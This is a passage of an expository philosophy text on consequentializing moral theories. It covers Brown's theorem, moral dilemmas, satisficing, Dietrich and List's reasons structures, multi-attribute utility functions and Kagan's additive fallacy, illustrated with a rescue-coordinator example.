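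This objection is less damaging if we consider each person separately. If the verdicts about Abe satisfy the other two conditions, the proof still gives him exactly one ranking, and the same goes for Bert. But the verdicts don't settle whether Abe's broken promise is worse on Abe's ranking than Bert's broken promise is on Bert's. We don't need to settle that to know what each of them may do, but we can't combine their rankings into one function for morality without adding something that the verdicts leave out.

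Some rules require still more rankings. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) discusses cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge. In one version, the agent who could push the man set the trolley going himself, so pushing would reduce the number of murders the agent commits from five to one. If pushing is still wrong, the ranking must be relative to the time of choice as well as to the agent. In an online discussion, *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, one commenter makes a similar point about lying. A single ranking for all times might recommend a lie today to prevent a lie tomorrow, which the rule against lying was supposed to forbid. The ranking must instead put infinite weight on not lying at the present moment, so a strict opponent of lying would have a new utility function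 at almost every moment.

### Choices with no permissible option

Suppose that the coordinator has promised to send her only boat to each of the two rocks, and that breaking a promise is always wrong. Whatever she does is wrong, so her situation is a moral dilemma. A theory that forbids violating any right also creates dilemmas if people's rights can conflict. No complete ranking can reproduce these verdicts, because it would put at least one of her options at the top, and a top-ranked option is permissible.

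Dreier responds that theories with dilemmas are implausible, so it doesn't matter if they can't be consequentialized. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, but he uses them to answer critics who worried that consequentialism is empty if every theory can be consequentialized. If consequentialism rules out dilemmas, it makes at least one claim that people can dispute.

The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each option is worse than some alternative, so all three are impermissible. But no utility function can represent this ranking, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

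Brown argues that an incomplete ranking does not help. If the coordinator's two options are unranked, neither is at least as good as the other, so neither is "best" in the theorem's sense. But Brown counts an option as one of the best if nothing is better than it. Suppose he promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. She later learns that the cathedral is not at least as impressive as Stonehenge, although Stonehenge is not more impressive either. Brown thinks she has no complaint. Likewise, a consequentialist must permit an option if no alternative is better, and a choice among finitely many options always includes one like this.

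Jussi Suikkanen's *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020) describes at least five ways to build consequentialist versions of theories that allow moral dilemmas. Given Brown's theorem, any version that works for choices among finitely many options must give up a complete and transitive ranking, or change the rule that exactly the top-ranked options are permissible.

### Choices that depend on the menu

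Some people find it too demanding to require the best. A satisficing theory permits any option that is good enough. Brown's example permits an option if its total welfare is at least 80 per cent of the total in every alternative. He compares two choices, which share the worlds worth 100 and 80:

| Worlds available | 80% of the best | Permissible | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80 and 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 | 80 |
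| 100, 80 and 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 | 60 |

When the world worth 120 is available, 100 is permissible and 80 is not, so a ranking that fits the verdicts must place 100 above 80. When 60 replaces 120, 100 and 80 are both permissible, so the ranking must place them level. No fixed ranking can do both. The verdicts violate dominance, because 100 rules out 80 in one choice but not in the other.

A satisficer ranks worlds by total welfare, just as a utilitarian does, so she can have a utility function for how good outcomes are. But she lacks a complete ranking in which the top-ranked options are exactly the permissible ones. Brown explains that "the good" in his theorem means whatever people ought to maximize, and a satisficer doesn't think they ought to maximize anything.

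Theories that let people sacrifice their own interests can have the same structure. In an example from the encyclopedia, you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin yourself would relieve more pain, but most people think you may give it away. Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism permits an option if it produces the most total good for everyone, or for everyone except the agent.

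Brown tests this theory on three worlds, (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number is the agent's welfare and the second is the other person's. When all three are available, (1, 1) is permissible because it has the highest total, and (0, 1) is permissible because no world is better for the other person, but (1, 0) is impermissible. If (1, 1) is removed, the remaining two worlds have equal totals, so both are permissible. Whether (1, 0) is permissible alongside (0, 1) therefore depends on whether (1, 1) is also available.

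Self-other utilitarianism lets people sacrifice their own welfare but not favor it. Portmore's variant permits both by adding a ranking that gives the agent's welfare ten times the normal weight. An option is permissible unless some alternative is better both on that ranking and on a ranking of other people's welfare. Suppose two tablets would relieve either your pain or that of two strangers, with each person's relief worth one unit. Keeping the tablets scores 10 against 2 on the weighted ranking, and giving them away scores 2 against 0 on the other, so you may do either. Brown classes both this theory and Sider's as violating dominance. According to the encyclopedia, the figure of ten also seems arbitrary.

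A choice can depend on the menu even when welfare totals are not involved. In Amartya Sen's best-known example, which Neumann discusses in *Choosing and Describing* (2007), a person always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small and a medium piece, she takes the small one. If the host adds a large piece, she takes the medium one, although the small piece is still there. This is sensible if good manners forbid taking the largest piece, and Sen denies that it is irrational. But no fixed ranking of the pieces by size fits both choices.

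### How much may a description include?

There are two ways to defend a single ranking against such examples. The first lets value depend on the menu as well as the agent, so that 80 is worse than 100 when 120 is available but not when the third option is 60. Brown objects again that the ranking is no longer unique, because each choice involves only one menu and so we can rearrange comparisons between menus however we like. The second uses an incomplete ranking, which can also reproduce the satisficer's verdicts, but Brown shows that more than one incomplete ranking will do so.

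The other defence is to describe the options more fully. Neumann argues that cases like Sen's leave out features crucial to the choice. The person choosing a piece of cake cares about more than its size, and "the medium piece, when it is the largest" is a different option from "the medium piece, with a larger one left for someone else". Once we describe the pieces this way, she doesn't reverse any preference.

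Anyone can use this defence for almost any theory. Once every option's description includes the agent, the time and the whole menu, agent neutrality and dominance rule nothing out, because they apply only to options that appear in more than one choice. We can then assign 1 to every permissible option and 0 to every impermissible one. This works even for a theory on which the coordinator must save the smaller group on Tuesdays and the larger group on other days. A commenter in the online discussion called such a function "as true as it is irrelevant". The method fails only for dilemmas, where every option is impermissible, because the options would all get 0, tie for the top and count as permissible.

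The triviality objection is that if finding a ranking requires such full descriptions, we learn nothing about a theory by showing that it has one.

But a richer description doesn't always make the ranking trivial. Suppose we describe each piece of cake only by its size and whether it is the largest on the plate. The polite guest prefers any piece that isn't the largest to any that is, and among the pieces that aren't the largest, she prefers bigger ones. This ranking fits both of her choices and implies that she will take the second-largest of four pieces, so it would be wrong if she took the third-largest. The 1-or-0 function implies nothing about a new choice until someone says which options are permissible.

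Redescribing the options works less well for satisficing. We could describe each option by whether it reaches 80 per cent of the best available, and rank those that do above those that don't. This ranking gives the right verdicts, but its only factor is the theory's test of permissibility. To separate useful descriptions from useless ones, we need to know which features of options and their circumstances the theory treats as reasons, and a list of verdicts doesn't include that information.

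### Same verdicts, different theories

Even a ranking that passes these tests may not capture the theory it came from. Brown illustrates the worry with a builder who is hired to paint a red house blue, but instead builds an exact replica in blue and leaves the original red. Likewise, a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts as a theory of duties may be a different theory, because the original may not imply anything about which outcomes are better. Brown solves this by defining "the good" as whatever people ought to maximize. Under that definition, a theory whose verdicts maximize one ranking already implies that there is a good.

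Dreier thinks we lose nothing by this, because we have no idea of a good outcome apart from our ideas about what to choose. Suppose one person says that equality helps make an act right but doesn't make its outcome good, and another says that equality makes the outcome good and so helps make the act right. Dreier thinks they differ only in wording, much like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

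Schroeder answers with a theory that Nozick considered, which tells people to maximize the happiness of all living beings within strict limits on what they may do to human beings. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain for one being can make up for a loss to another, whereas the limits only sort acts into permitted and forbidden. This difference gives someone who holds the theory a good reason to call happiness good and to treat the limits as something other than a good.

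A combined ranking can also omit distinctions that matter to the theory. Schroeder imagines a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say this is wrong even though it leads to a better outcome. A consequentialized ranking can place the act no higher than just below the worst permissible option, next to acts such as giving slightly too little to charity. The ranking shows that both acts are wrong, but not that only the doctor's made things better.

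Schroeder finds a practical version of this problem in health economics. Economists often compare treatments using disability-adjusted life years, a measure that adds up the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. The measure can be adjusted to reflect who gets the benefits. But when Christopher Murray explained it in 1996, he proposed adjusting it only for values on which there was a consensus. He cited evidence that most people care about distribution, but the evidence on the details conflicted, so he kept the default, which was the simplest version and left distribution out.

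Other critics say that consequentializers get the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking it is wrong. Portmore replies that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Christopher Howard objects that this gives the wrong explanation in cases where the mafia will kill five people unless you kill a sixth. The reason not to kill should be the value of the person you would kill, not a preference for not being a killer yourself. The encyclopedia answers that Portmore can accept this, since the victim's value may be the reason you ought to rank the outcome in which you don't kill higher, and that ranking then explains the verdict.

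Paul Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, doubts that such a ranking can match the original theory's verdicts. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. An honest customer pays because she owes the money. Both do the right thing, but Hurley argues that Aristotelian and Kantian theories also include verdicts on whether a person acts rightly, which depends on her reasons. If the ranking ignores the gangster's reasons, it misses that verdict. If it includes them, the best outcome is that someone does the right act for what the original theory counts as the right reasons. Hurley concludes that this merely reproduces the original theory.

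A consequentializer may say that the extra verdict is about the gangster's character, not his act. Hurley replies that doing the right thing for bad reasons is a defective way to act, just as believing a truth for bad reasons is defective and falls short of knowledge. The gangster, for example, will stop paying as soon as he learns that the security camera is broken. If Hurley is right, Aristotelians and Kantians have no reason to call themselves consequentialists. But a ranking that includes people's reasons could still represent their verdicts, which is all a utility function needs to do.

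The ranking of outcomes may not settle the verdicts by itself. In an example by Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, nothing much will happen if you raise neither or only the right, and something dreadful will happen if you raise only the left. You could raise both, but you know that if you raise the left, you won't in fact raise the right. Philosophers who agree on how all the outcomes rank still disagree about whether you should raise your left arm. Some think you shouldn't, because of what would follow, and others think you should, because it is part of the best thing you could do.

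Even without these problems, consequentializing may not give Portmore the advantage he wanted. Muñoz argues that people find it hard to see how producing the best outcome could be wrong because they think of acting as just producing outcomes. In the simplest footbridge case, pushing the man leads to fewer deaths, so the consequentializer explains why it is wrong by saying that the killing is bad in itself. But if killing is worse than letting die even when the effects are the same, there is more to an act than what it produces. The man's right not to be pushed could then make the act wrong directly. One reply is that every act produces itself, so a killing at least produces a killing. Muñoz answers that this makes a difference only if killing and letting die are already different acts.

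Sachs (2008) argues in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* that the method helps both consequentialists and believers in duties. Once Portmore has found a ranking on which a theory of duties never forbids the best outcome, the theory's supporters can usually adopt that ranking too, unless the theory already has its own view about which outcomes are better, as Ross's does. They can then agree that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible, and still hold that acts are right because they fulfil duties. Portmore can insist that an act is right because the agent has reason to prefer its outcome, which believers in duties will deny. The two sides then disagree again, but now about what makes acts right, and they can use the same utility function.

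## Choosing the factors when the verdicts are the same

A ranking built from a theory's verdicts doesn't explain them. If someone asks why one option is permissible and another isn't, answering "because it ranks higher" raises the question of what makes it rank higher. Dietrich and List developed a way to represent moral theories that includes this explanation. They describe each theory by a "reasons structure", which specifies which properties matter in each choice and which sets of properties outweigh which others.

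A context is a situation in which someone has to choose. It fixes the available options, and its description can include who is choosing, when, and under what customs. The same option can appear in several contexts. Dietrich and List therefore ask which properties an option has in a given context, and they distinguish three kinds, which a restaurant menu illustrates:

- An option property depends only on the option. A vegetarian dish is vegetarian whatever else is on the menu.
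- A context property depends only on the context. If the menu offers at least two dishes, that is so whichever dish we are considering.
- A relational property depends on both. A dish can be the most calorific on one menu but not on another.

Let N(K) be the set of properties that matter in context K, and N(x, K) the set of those that option x has in K. The weighing relation A ⊵ B means that the set of properties A at least weakly outweighs the set B. Option x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y. We list the properties of each option, cross out those that don't matter in this context, and compare what is left. Different properties can matter in different contexts, but only if the contexts differ in some context property.

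For a utilitarian, the properties that matter all have the form "the total welfare is w", and a higher w outweighs a lower one. Someone who wants to minimize rights violations needs a property for each violation, and ranks smaller sets of violations above larger ones. On a stricter view, only the empty set outweighs anything, so an option is permissible only if it violates no rights. If every available option violates someone's right, nothing is permissible. A reasons structure, unlike a complete ranking of options, can represent such a dilemma, because a set of properties need not even weakly outweigh itself.

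### One dying patient and billions of slight impairments

Dietrich and List apply their framework to an example that Alex Voorhoeve discussed, based on Larry Temkin's work. The options are to cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion people from a very slight one. Suppose the total welfare is 5,000 if we cure the young person, 10,000 if we help the 10,000, and 15,000 if we help the billions.

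Many people would help the 10,000 rather than the patient, because that does more good in total. For the same reason, they would help the billions rather than the 10,000. But they would cure the patient rather than help the billions, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a very slight impairment. These judgements form a cycle, so no transitive ranking fits them. Temkin takes examples like this as evidence that "better than" is not transitive.

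Dietrich and List keep transitivity by adding a relational property, disrespect. An option is disrespectful if there is an alternative such that someone loses far more from the choice of this option over the alternative than anyone would lose from the opposite choice. Helping the billions is disrespectful when curing the patient is also possible, but not otherwise. The other two options are never disrespectful in this example. The weighing relation places every option without disrespect above every option with it, and within each group it prefers more welfare. The verdicts are then:

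| Available options | Properties that matter | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, 10,000 | 5,000; 10,000 | Help the 10,000 |
| 10,000, billions | 10,000; 15,000 | Help the billions |
| Patient, billions | 5,000; 15,000 with disrespect | Cure the patient |
| All three | 5,000; 10,000; 15,000 with disrespect | Help the 10,000 |

The weighing relation is transitive, although the choices seemed cyclic, because helping the billions has different properties in different contexts. We can give each set of properties a number, such as 6 for a welfare of 15,000 without disrespect and 3 for the same welfare with disrespect. This is a utility function, but it applies to options in their contexts, so it can't give "help the billions" the same number in every context.

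We can reach the same verdicts about the three pairs without counting disrespect as a factor. We could say that only total welfare matters and use a circular weighing relation, on which 10,000 outweighs 5,000, 15,000 outweighs 10,000, and 5,000 outweighs 15,000. But when all three options are available, each is outweighed by another, so none is permissible. Dietrich and List also consider a different test, on which the permissible options are those that outweigh the most alternatives. All three options pass this test, because each outweighs one of the others.

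A person's verdict about the three-way choice therefore helps to show which theory she holds. It doesn't show that disrespect is the right name for the extra factor, because the definition only compares people's losses. Someone who thinks that helping the billions is unfair to the patient, rather than disrespectful, could use the same definition and reach the same verdict in every choice.

### What verdicts reveal and what they hide

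Dietrich and List call this problem the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content (a theory's verdicts). They ask which features of a theory we could detect if we knew all its verdicts.

We can never tell from the verdicts alone whether different things matter in different places. Suppose a theory makes only welfare relevant in one town and only people's entitlements relevant in another, because the towns have different customs. Dietrich and List call such a theory relativist. They prove that whenever a set of verdicts has a reasons structure, it also has one in which the same properties matter in every context.

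We can build the second structure from the first by counting every available property as relevant everywhere, including context properties such as which town we are in. Under the new weighing relation, we compare two sets of properties by identifying the town from their context properties and then using only the properties that mattered there in the original theory. These comparisons never conflict, because contexts with the same context properties also have the same relevant properties. The verdicts stay the same, but now welfare, entitlements and local custom matter in both towns. A relativist and a universalist could therefore agree about every choice anyone might face.

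But the universalist has to accept context or relational properties as factors, and verdicts can reveal that a theory needs them. Dietrich and List define a consequentialist theory as one in which only option properties matter. The polite rule against taking the largest piece of cake isn't consequentialist by this definition, because whether a piece is the largest depends on the other pieces on the plate. Dreier and Portmore use a wider definition that lets consequentialists consider who is acting, but this doesn't make the cake rule consequentialist.

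We can likewise learn from verdicts that it matters who is choosing, without learning how it matters. Alf is Alfie's parent, and Bert is Bertie's. Suppose parents should promote every child's welfare but give their own child's welfare double weight. One option gives Alfie 5 units of welfare and Bertie 4, and another gives Alfie 3 and Bertie 7. Alf should choose the first, because by his weighting it scores 14 and the second scores 13. Bert should choose the second, because by his weighting it scores 17 and the first scores 13. No theory can give both verdicts if it counts only the two children's welfare and weighs it the same way for every chooser.

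We could explain the difference by taking the factors to be Alfie's welfare and Bertie's welfare, with weights that change with the parent. Or we could take them to be "the welfare of the agent's child" and "the welfare of the other child", with weights that are always two to one. Both give the same verdicts, so we can't say what weight Alfie's welfare has until we say which factors we are using.

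The verdicts may also rule out a transitive weighing relation. Suppose option x always makes y impermissible, but z is permissible alongside either. If each option has one fixed property that matters, then x's property must outweigh y's while z's ties with both, so the relation is not transitive. A richer list of properties could remove the problem, as adding disrespect did in the case of the dying patient. Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible moral theories need an intransitive relation.

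### Which properties may count?

If any property at all may count as a factor, every possible set of verdicts has a reasons structure. For each option x and context K, we can introduce the property "being option x in context K" and stipulate that it outweighs the corresponding properties of the alternatives whenever x is permissible in K. This explains nothing, like the function that assigned 1 to permissible options and 0 to the rest. Dietrich and List call a theory monist if each option has exactly one property that matters in each context, so this construction would also make every theory monist.

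A less trivial method combines the original factors. A rescue coordinator who cares about lives and promises can replace those two factors with combined properties such as "saves exactly five and breaks the promise" and "saves exactly one and keeps the promise". Each option has exactly one of these properties, and we can rank them in the same order as the original sets of factors. The coordinator's theory now has a single factor per option, but she still cares about two things. Heathwood's objection to inventing the property of "being either pleasure or knowledge" applies here too.

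If we don't allow such combinations, we need more than one factor to explain some verdicts. In the example of the dying patient, total welfare alone can't explain why we should cure the patient rather than help the billions, at least if more welfare is always better. Disrespect alone can't explain why we should help the billions rather than the 10,000. Whether a theory can be written with one factor therefore depends on which properties we allow as factors.

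Dietrich and List suggest that we might admit only properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. They do not develop these criteria, and each is hard to apply without first taking a side in a moral dispute.

*Naturalness.* Philosophers call a property natural if the things that have it really resemble one another. Being made of copper is natural, unlike being either copper or a sonnet. If we use science to decide which resemblances are real, the number of deaths is more natural than a broken promise, and a right may not be natural at all. We would then exclude promises and rights without any argument that they don't matter. If we look for real moral resemblances instead, we need a moral theory to identify them.

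A factor's simplicity depends on the words we start with. Defining disrespect in terms of welfare losses takes a long sentence, but one word is enough if we already have the concept. Total welfare is simple only if each person's welfare is a number and it makes sense to add the numbers up. Taurek would deny that adding them makes sense. A rule for choosing factors already favours the utilitarian if it treats total welfare as one simple property but "saves five and breaks the promise" as an artificial combination.

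Salience has the opposite bias. One dying young person is easier to notice and care about than a total made up of billions of tiny benefits, so choosing factors by salience favours curing the patient, which is the judgement in dispute. People have also found caste and skin colour highly salient, but that is no reason to consider them when deciding whom to rescue.

These criteria also fail to exclude some absurd factors. The day of the week is simple and salient, so a theory on which the coordinator should save the smaller group on Tuesdays meets both criteria. The day surely makes no moral difference, but that is a moral judgement and does not follow from either criterion.

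A more neutral rule would ban properties that refer to a particular person or occasion. This excludes "being option x in context K" and doesn't favour any familiar theory. *Going Algorithmic* (Baumann 2025) discusses the same problem for theories made of commandments. Sachs had suggested that a believer in duties could copy any consequentialist's verdicts by listing an instruction for each case, such as "don't kill Jones". Moral principles don't normally name individuals, but, as Shelly Kagan suggested, we can replace the name with a description so detailed that it fits only one situation. The ban is therefore easy to evade, and a stricter one would have to limit how detailed a description can be. A particularist, who thinks that the details of each case can change what counts as a reason, would have grounds to object to such a limit.

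The choice of factors is still not arbitrary. We can defend a factor by comparing two situations that differ only in that factor and asking whether the difference matters, as Sen and Williams proposed. The test works well for the day of the week. But it can't help us choose between two properties that always occur together, because no situation has one without the other.

### Does the choice make a difference?

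Dreier thinks that theories with the same verdicts differ only in wording, and that asking which of them has the correct factors is therefore pointless. Portmore disagrees because moral theories also explain what makes acts right. A utilitarian and a Kantian might agree that people should always maximize total utility, but the Kantian would say they should do so because this is how we treat humanity as an end in itself.

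Portmore uses this example to show that consequentializing also works in reverse. To "Kantianize" utilitarianism, we keep its verdicts and add that an act treats humanity as an end in itself if and only if it gives equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximizing total utility. If every theory were consequentialist because it has a consequentialist version, every theory would also be Kantian because it has a Kantian version. Portmore finds this absurd, since the two views are rivals. Dreier accepts the reverse method but denies that the views are rivals when their verdicts match.

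One argument for Dreier starts with the fact that the verdicts must match in every possible case, not just in actual ones. In every possible case, then, an act would treat humanity as an end if and only if its outcome ranked highest. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless "treats humanity as an end" and "has the highest-ranked outcome" were two names for one property.

Baumann replies that "because", unlike "if and only if", has a direction. The Kantian thinks an act is right because it respects people, and the consequentialist thinks it is right because of its outcome. They can agree that the two features always go together and still disagree about which one makes the act right. Dreier can answer that we should translate the explanations too. If a Kantian says an act is wrong because it shows disrespect, the consequentialist can say it is wrong because one of its consequences is that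 someone has shown disrespect.

This translation is harder for some explanations than for others. Frances Kamm explains the rule against killing one person to save several by saying that people are inviolable, meaning that it is impermissible to violate them in this way. Schroeder points out that our acts can change whether a person is violated, but not whether she is inviolable. A consequentialist can count each violation as a bad outcome, but that does not explain the rule by a status that people have whatever happens to them. Baumann thinks such examples make Dreier's view less attractive but do not refute it. Dreier offers his main premise, about what we mean by a good outcome, only as a suspicion.

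The explanations also affect how people change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a believer who accepts every utilitarian verdict because she thinks that God is perfectly good and wills us to maximize pleasure. If she came to believe that God wills us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that doing so is right. An ordinary utilitarian who came to believe the same thing about God would not have to. We could not predict this difference from their verdicts alone.

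Dietrich and List compare this dispute to the one over rival scientific theories that fit the same observations, a problem that W. V. Quine raised. Instrumentalists aren't troubled by the problem, because they think a theory's main purpose is to account for observations, and that unobservable things such as electrons are useful devices for doing so. Realists think that at most one of the rival theories is true. Verdicts correspond to observations, and reasons to electrons. Dreier resembles the instrumentalist. Dietrich and List think that anyone who cares about moral reasons should side with the realist and regard theories with different reasons as different theories.

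The comparison clarifies what is in dispute, but it doesn't show that realism about moral reasons is true. A scientific realist can point out that theories about electrons have successfully predicted new observations. It is less clear what would count as similar success for a theory of moral reasons, especially when its rival was designed to produce the same verdicts.

In science, some of these rivals are hard to take seriously. The philosopher André Kukla described how to construct one by keeping the original theory for whenever somebody is observing and saying that the universe follows other laws when nobody is. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann argues that the methods for constructing moral rivals are less bizarre, because they use ideas that philosophers already defend for other reasons, such as agent-relative value. Hurley objects that the ranking in a consequentialized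 theory can be an "explanatory fifth wheel", since the original theory's reasons still provide the whole explanation. Baumann answers that someone could have reached the same ranking independently, by adjusting her judgements about outcomes and acts until they fit together. That answer protects some consequentialized theories, but not those whose rankings people would accept only to copy another theory's verdicts.

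Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) gives an example that doesn't depend on a recipe. Parfit argued that the best versions of three theories support the same principles: a Kantian theory based on principles that everyone could will everyone to accept, T. M. Scanlon's theory based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a form of consequentialism that assesses rules rather than single acts. He described their supporters as climbing the same mountain from different sides. Many philosophers reject parts of the argument, but if it succeeds, three separately developed theories give the same verdicts, and we still have to ask which of them, if any, gives the right reasons.

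We may make progress by looking at judgements that aren't about what to do. Suppose a man named Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and your child is in the slightly smaller group. The encyclopedia suggests that Sergio ought to save the larger group but that you ought to prefer that he save your child's, so what you should hope for doesn't follow from what he should do. Schroeder thinks goodness might have its own role in determining what people should desire, hope for or regret. Two theories could then agree about every act and still differ about which outcome a bystander should hope for. Someone who shares Dreier's view can count these judgements as further verdicts and ask whether theories that also agreed about hope and regret would still differ in anything but their words.

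## Combining factors: weights, interactions and context

Once the staff of the rescue station have agreed on a list of factors, they need a rule for combining them. The simplest is a weighted sum, which multiplies the amount of each factor by a fixed weight and adds the results. Under the rates the station has already agreed, an option scores 1 for each expected survivor, 2 if the coordinator keeps her promise and 0.5 if she holds a fair draw.

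### Weights depend on units and ranges

A weight is the value of one unit of a factor, so we can't interpret it without knowing the unit. The weight is 1 on survivors and 2 on the promise, but this doesn't mean that the staff care more about promises than about lives. If they counted survivors in groups of five, the weight on survivors would become 5 and the weight on the promise would stay at 2, yet every option would keep the same score.

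Many scoring systems hide the unit by converting every factor to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best level in some range. Suppose the staff do this for lives and promises, leave fairness aside, and give lives a weight of 60% and promises 40%. If the range for lives runs from no survivors to five, saving the five scores 0.6. Saving the one person and keeping the promise scores 0.6 × 1/5 + 0.4 = 0.52, so the staff send the boat to the five.

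Then a ferry company opens a route past the rocks, and the staff extend the range to fifty survivors. Saving the five now scores 0.6 × 5/50 = 0.06, and saving the one scores 0.6 × 1/50 + 0.4 = 0.412, so the boat goes to the one person. Nothing on the rocks has changed, and the staff still give the weights as 60% and 40%, but extending the range has raised the value of a promise from three and a third lives to about thirty-three.

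Decision analysts avoid this mistake by asking about specific trade-offs, such as how many extra survivors would make up for breaking a particular promise. The answer sets the weight for a given range, and if the range changes, the analyst recalculates the weight so that the trade-off stays the same.

### When factors can be added

Even with clear units, a weighted sum fits only some moral views. Suppose the coordinator may have made her promise because the person on the smaller rock lied to her. If he was honest, she thinks that saving him and keeping her word is better than saving two others and breaking it, but if he lied, she thinks it is worse. Her comparison of lives and promises depends on a third factor, whether he lied, so those two factors are not separable from it. No weighted sum of the three can match her ranking, because the third factor would add the same amount to both options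 and cancel out.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that separability is also sufficient in many cases. Suppose a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, the factors vary continuously, and at least three of them matter. If every group of factors is separable from the rest, we can give each level of each factor a number and rank options by the total. The numbers are unique, except that we can add a constant to all of one factor's numbers or multiply every factor's numbers by the same positive number.

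With only two factors, separability holds whenever more of each factor is always better, but many rankings like that can't be represented as sums. A further condition rules those out. Let a, b and c be levels of the first factor, and p, q and r levels of the second. If (a, q) is as good as (b, p), and (b, r) is as good as (c, q), then (a, r) must be as good as (c, p). Any sum satisfies this condition, because adding the equations for the first two comparisons and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the third.

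A function can pass these tests without being written as a sum. Multiplying three positive scores gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. When only the order of the options matters, a product and a sum can therefore represent the same ranking, and neither is more correct than the other.

### Adding factors under risk

Under risk, a sum and a product are no longer interchangeable, because the sizes of the differences matter. Suppose the station borrows a second boat, so that the coordinator could save the five and also keep her promise to send a boat to the one person. Both boats are unreliable, and she can choose between two plans:

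- Plan A gives an even chance that the five live and she keeps the promise, or that the five die and she breaks it.
- Plan B gives an even chance that the five live and she breaks the promise, or that the five die and she keeps it.

Each plan gives the five a 50% chance of living and the promise a 50% chance of being kept. If her utility function adds the value of the lives to the value of the promise, the plans have the same expected utility and she must be indifferent between them, but she might not be. Someone who dreads complete failure will prefer B, and someone who thinks a kept promise is little comfort after five deaths will prefer A.

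Indifference between all gambles of this kind is called additive independence. It means that the ranking of gambles depends only on the separate probabilities of each factor's levels, and it holds exactly when the utility function is a sum. To see why it implies a sum, suppose x₀ and y₀ are the worst levels of two factors and (x₀, y₀) has a utility of 0. Indifference between an even chance of (x, y) or (x₀, y₀) and an even chance of (x, y₀) or (x₀, y) then implies that u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y), where the first term depends only on x and the second only on y.

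When this condition fails, a weaker one may still hold. A factor is utility independent of the others if the ranking of gambles on that factor, with the others held fixed, doesn't depend on the levels at which we fix them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, showed what follows if each of two factors is utility independent of the other:

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + k·k₁k₂·u₁(x)u₂(y)

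u₁, u₂ and u each run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The last term is an interaction, which makes the value of one factor depend on the level of the other. If k is 0, the function is a sum. Otherwise, we can rewrite it as a product, 1 + ku = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂). The same pattern extends to any number of factors if every group of them is utility independent of the rest.

The coordinator can find k₁ by asking what chance of complete success, with complete failure otherwise, would be as good as saving the five for certain but breaking the promise. If her answer is 0.6, and her answer for keeping the promise while the five die is 0.2, the two add up to 0.8, so the interaction term must supply the other 0.2 when both go well. Plan A then has an expected utility of 0.5 and plan B has 0.4. If her answers were 0.8 and 0.5 instead, the interaction term would be −0.3, and plan B would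 have the higher expected utility, at 0.65 compared with 0.5 for plan A.

The product form has only one constant, k, for all interactions, so it can't represent the view of a coordinator who thinks lying affects the value of a promise but not the value of a life. She needs a separate coefficient for each combination of factors that interact.

### Kagan and the additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often assume that moral factors add up, without testing the assumption. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) describes a rescuer who must steal a boat to reach a drowning person, who may also be the rescuer's wife. Whether the rescue is required or forbidden is a function of the life at stake, the owner's rights and any special obligation, but that function need not be a sum. Kagan (1988) had already argued in *The additive fallacy* that a common way of testing factors depends on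 assuming that they add up.

James Rachels used the method in 1975 to ask whether killing is worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones comes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought Jones behaved as badly as Smith and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. His argument has this structure:

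1. The two cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
2. The two men act equally badly.
3. If a factor makes no difference in one pair of cases that are otherwise alike, it makes no difference in any.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself.

The same method can support the opposite conclusion. In a pair of cases by Philippa Foot, rescuers are driving to save five people from the tide. They are permitted to drive past one person who also needs help, but not to drive over one person trapped on the road. Here killing seems much worse than letting die. If a factor that matters in one pair matters in every pair, Rachels must be wrong about the bath cases.

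Kagan rejects the assumption that both arguments share, which he calls the ubiquity thesis. The thesis would be true if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If killing contributes −80 compared with letting die, and the other factors contribute c in both cases, the difference is (c − 80) − c = −80, whatever c is. But if the factors interact, the difference can depend on the other factors, so killing could be worse than letting die in Foot's road case and no worse in Rachels's bathroom case.

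Self-defence shows how one factor might change the weight of another. Suppose an attacker is about to kill you, and you can either push him into a pit or let him walk into it without warning him. Both seem permissible, and many people see no moral difference between them, though they would see a large one if he were an innocent passer-by. Let killing an innocent person score −100 and letting him die score −20. The gap of 80 remains if self-defence adds 100 to both scores, but disappears if it multiplies both by 0.

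Someone who defends adding the factors can answer that two acts may both be permissible without being equally good. With 100 added, pushing the attacker scores 0 and letting him fall scores 80, so both could pass the threshold for permissibility while the second is still better. This reply works for the example, but arguing from one pair of cases to all others still requires a reason to believe that the factors add up, and a single pair can't provide one.

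This also limits what we can learn from the test that Sen and Williams proposed for choosing factors, which compares two situations that differ in only one respect. If Ms B's freedom to read makes one situation better than another, liberty matters in that comparison, but we can't infer that it matters by the same amount in others. If neither situation is better, we can infer even less, because the factor may matter only in combination with something that both situations lack.

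### Organic unities and holism

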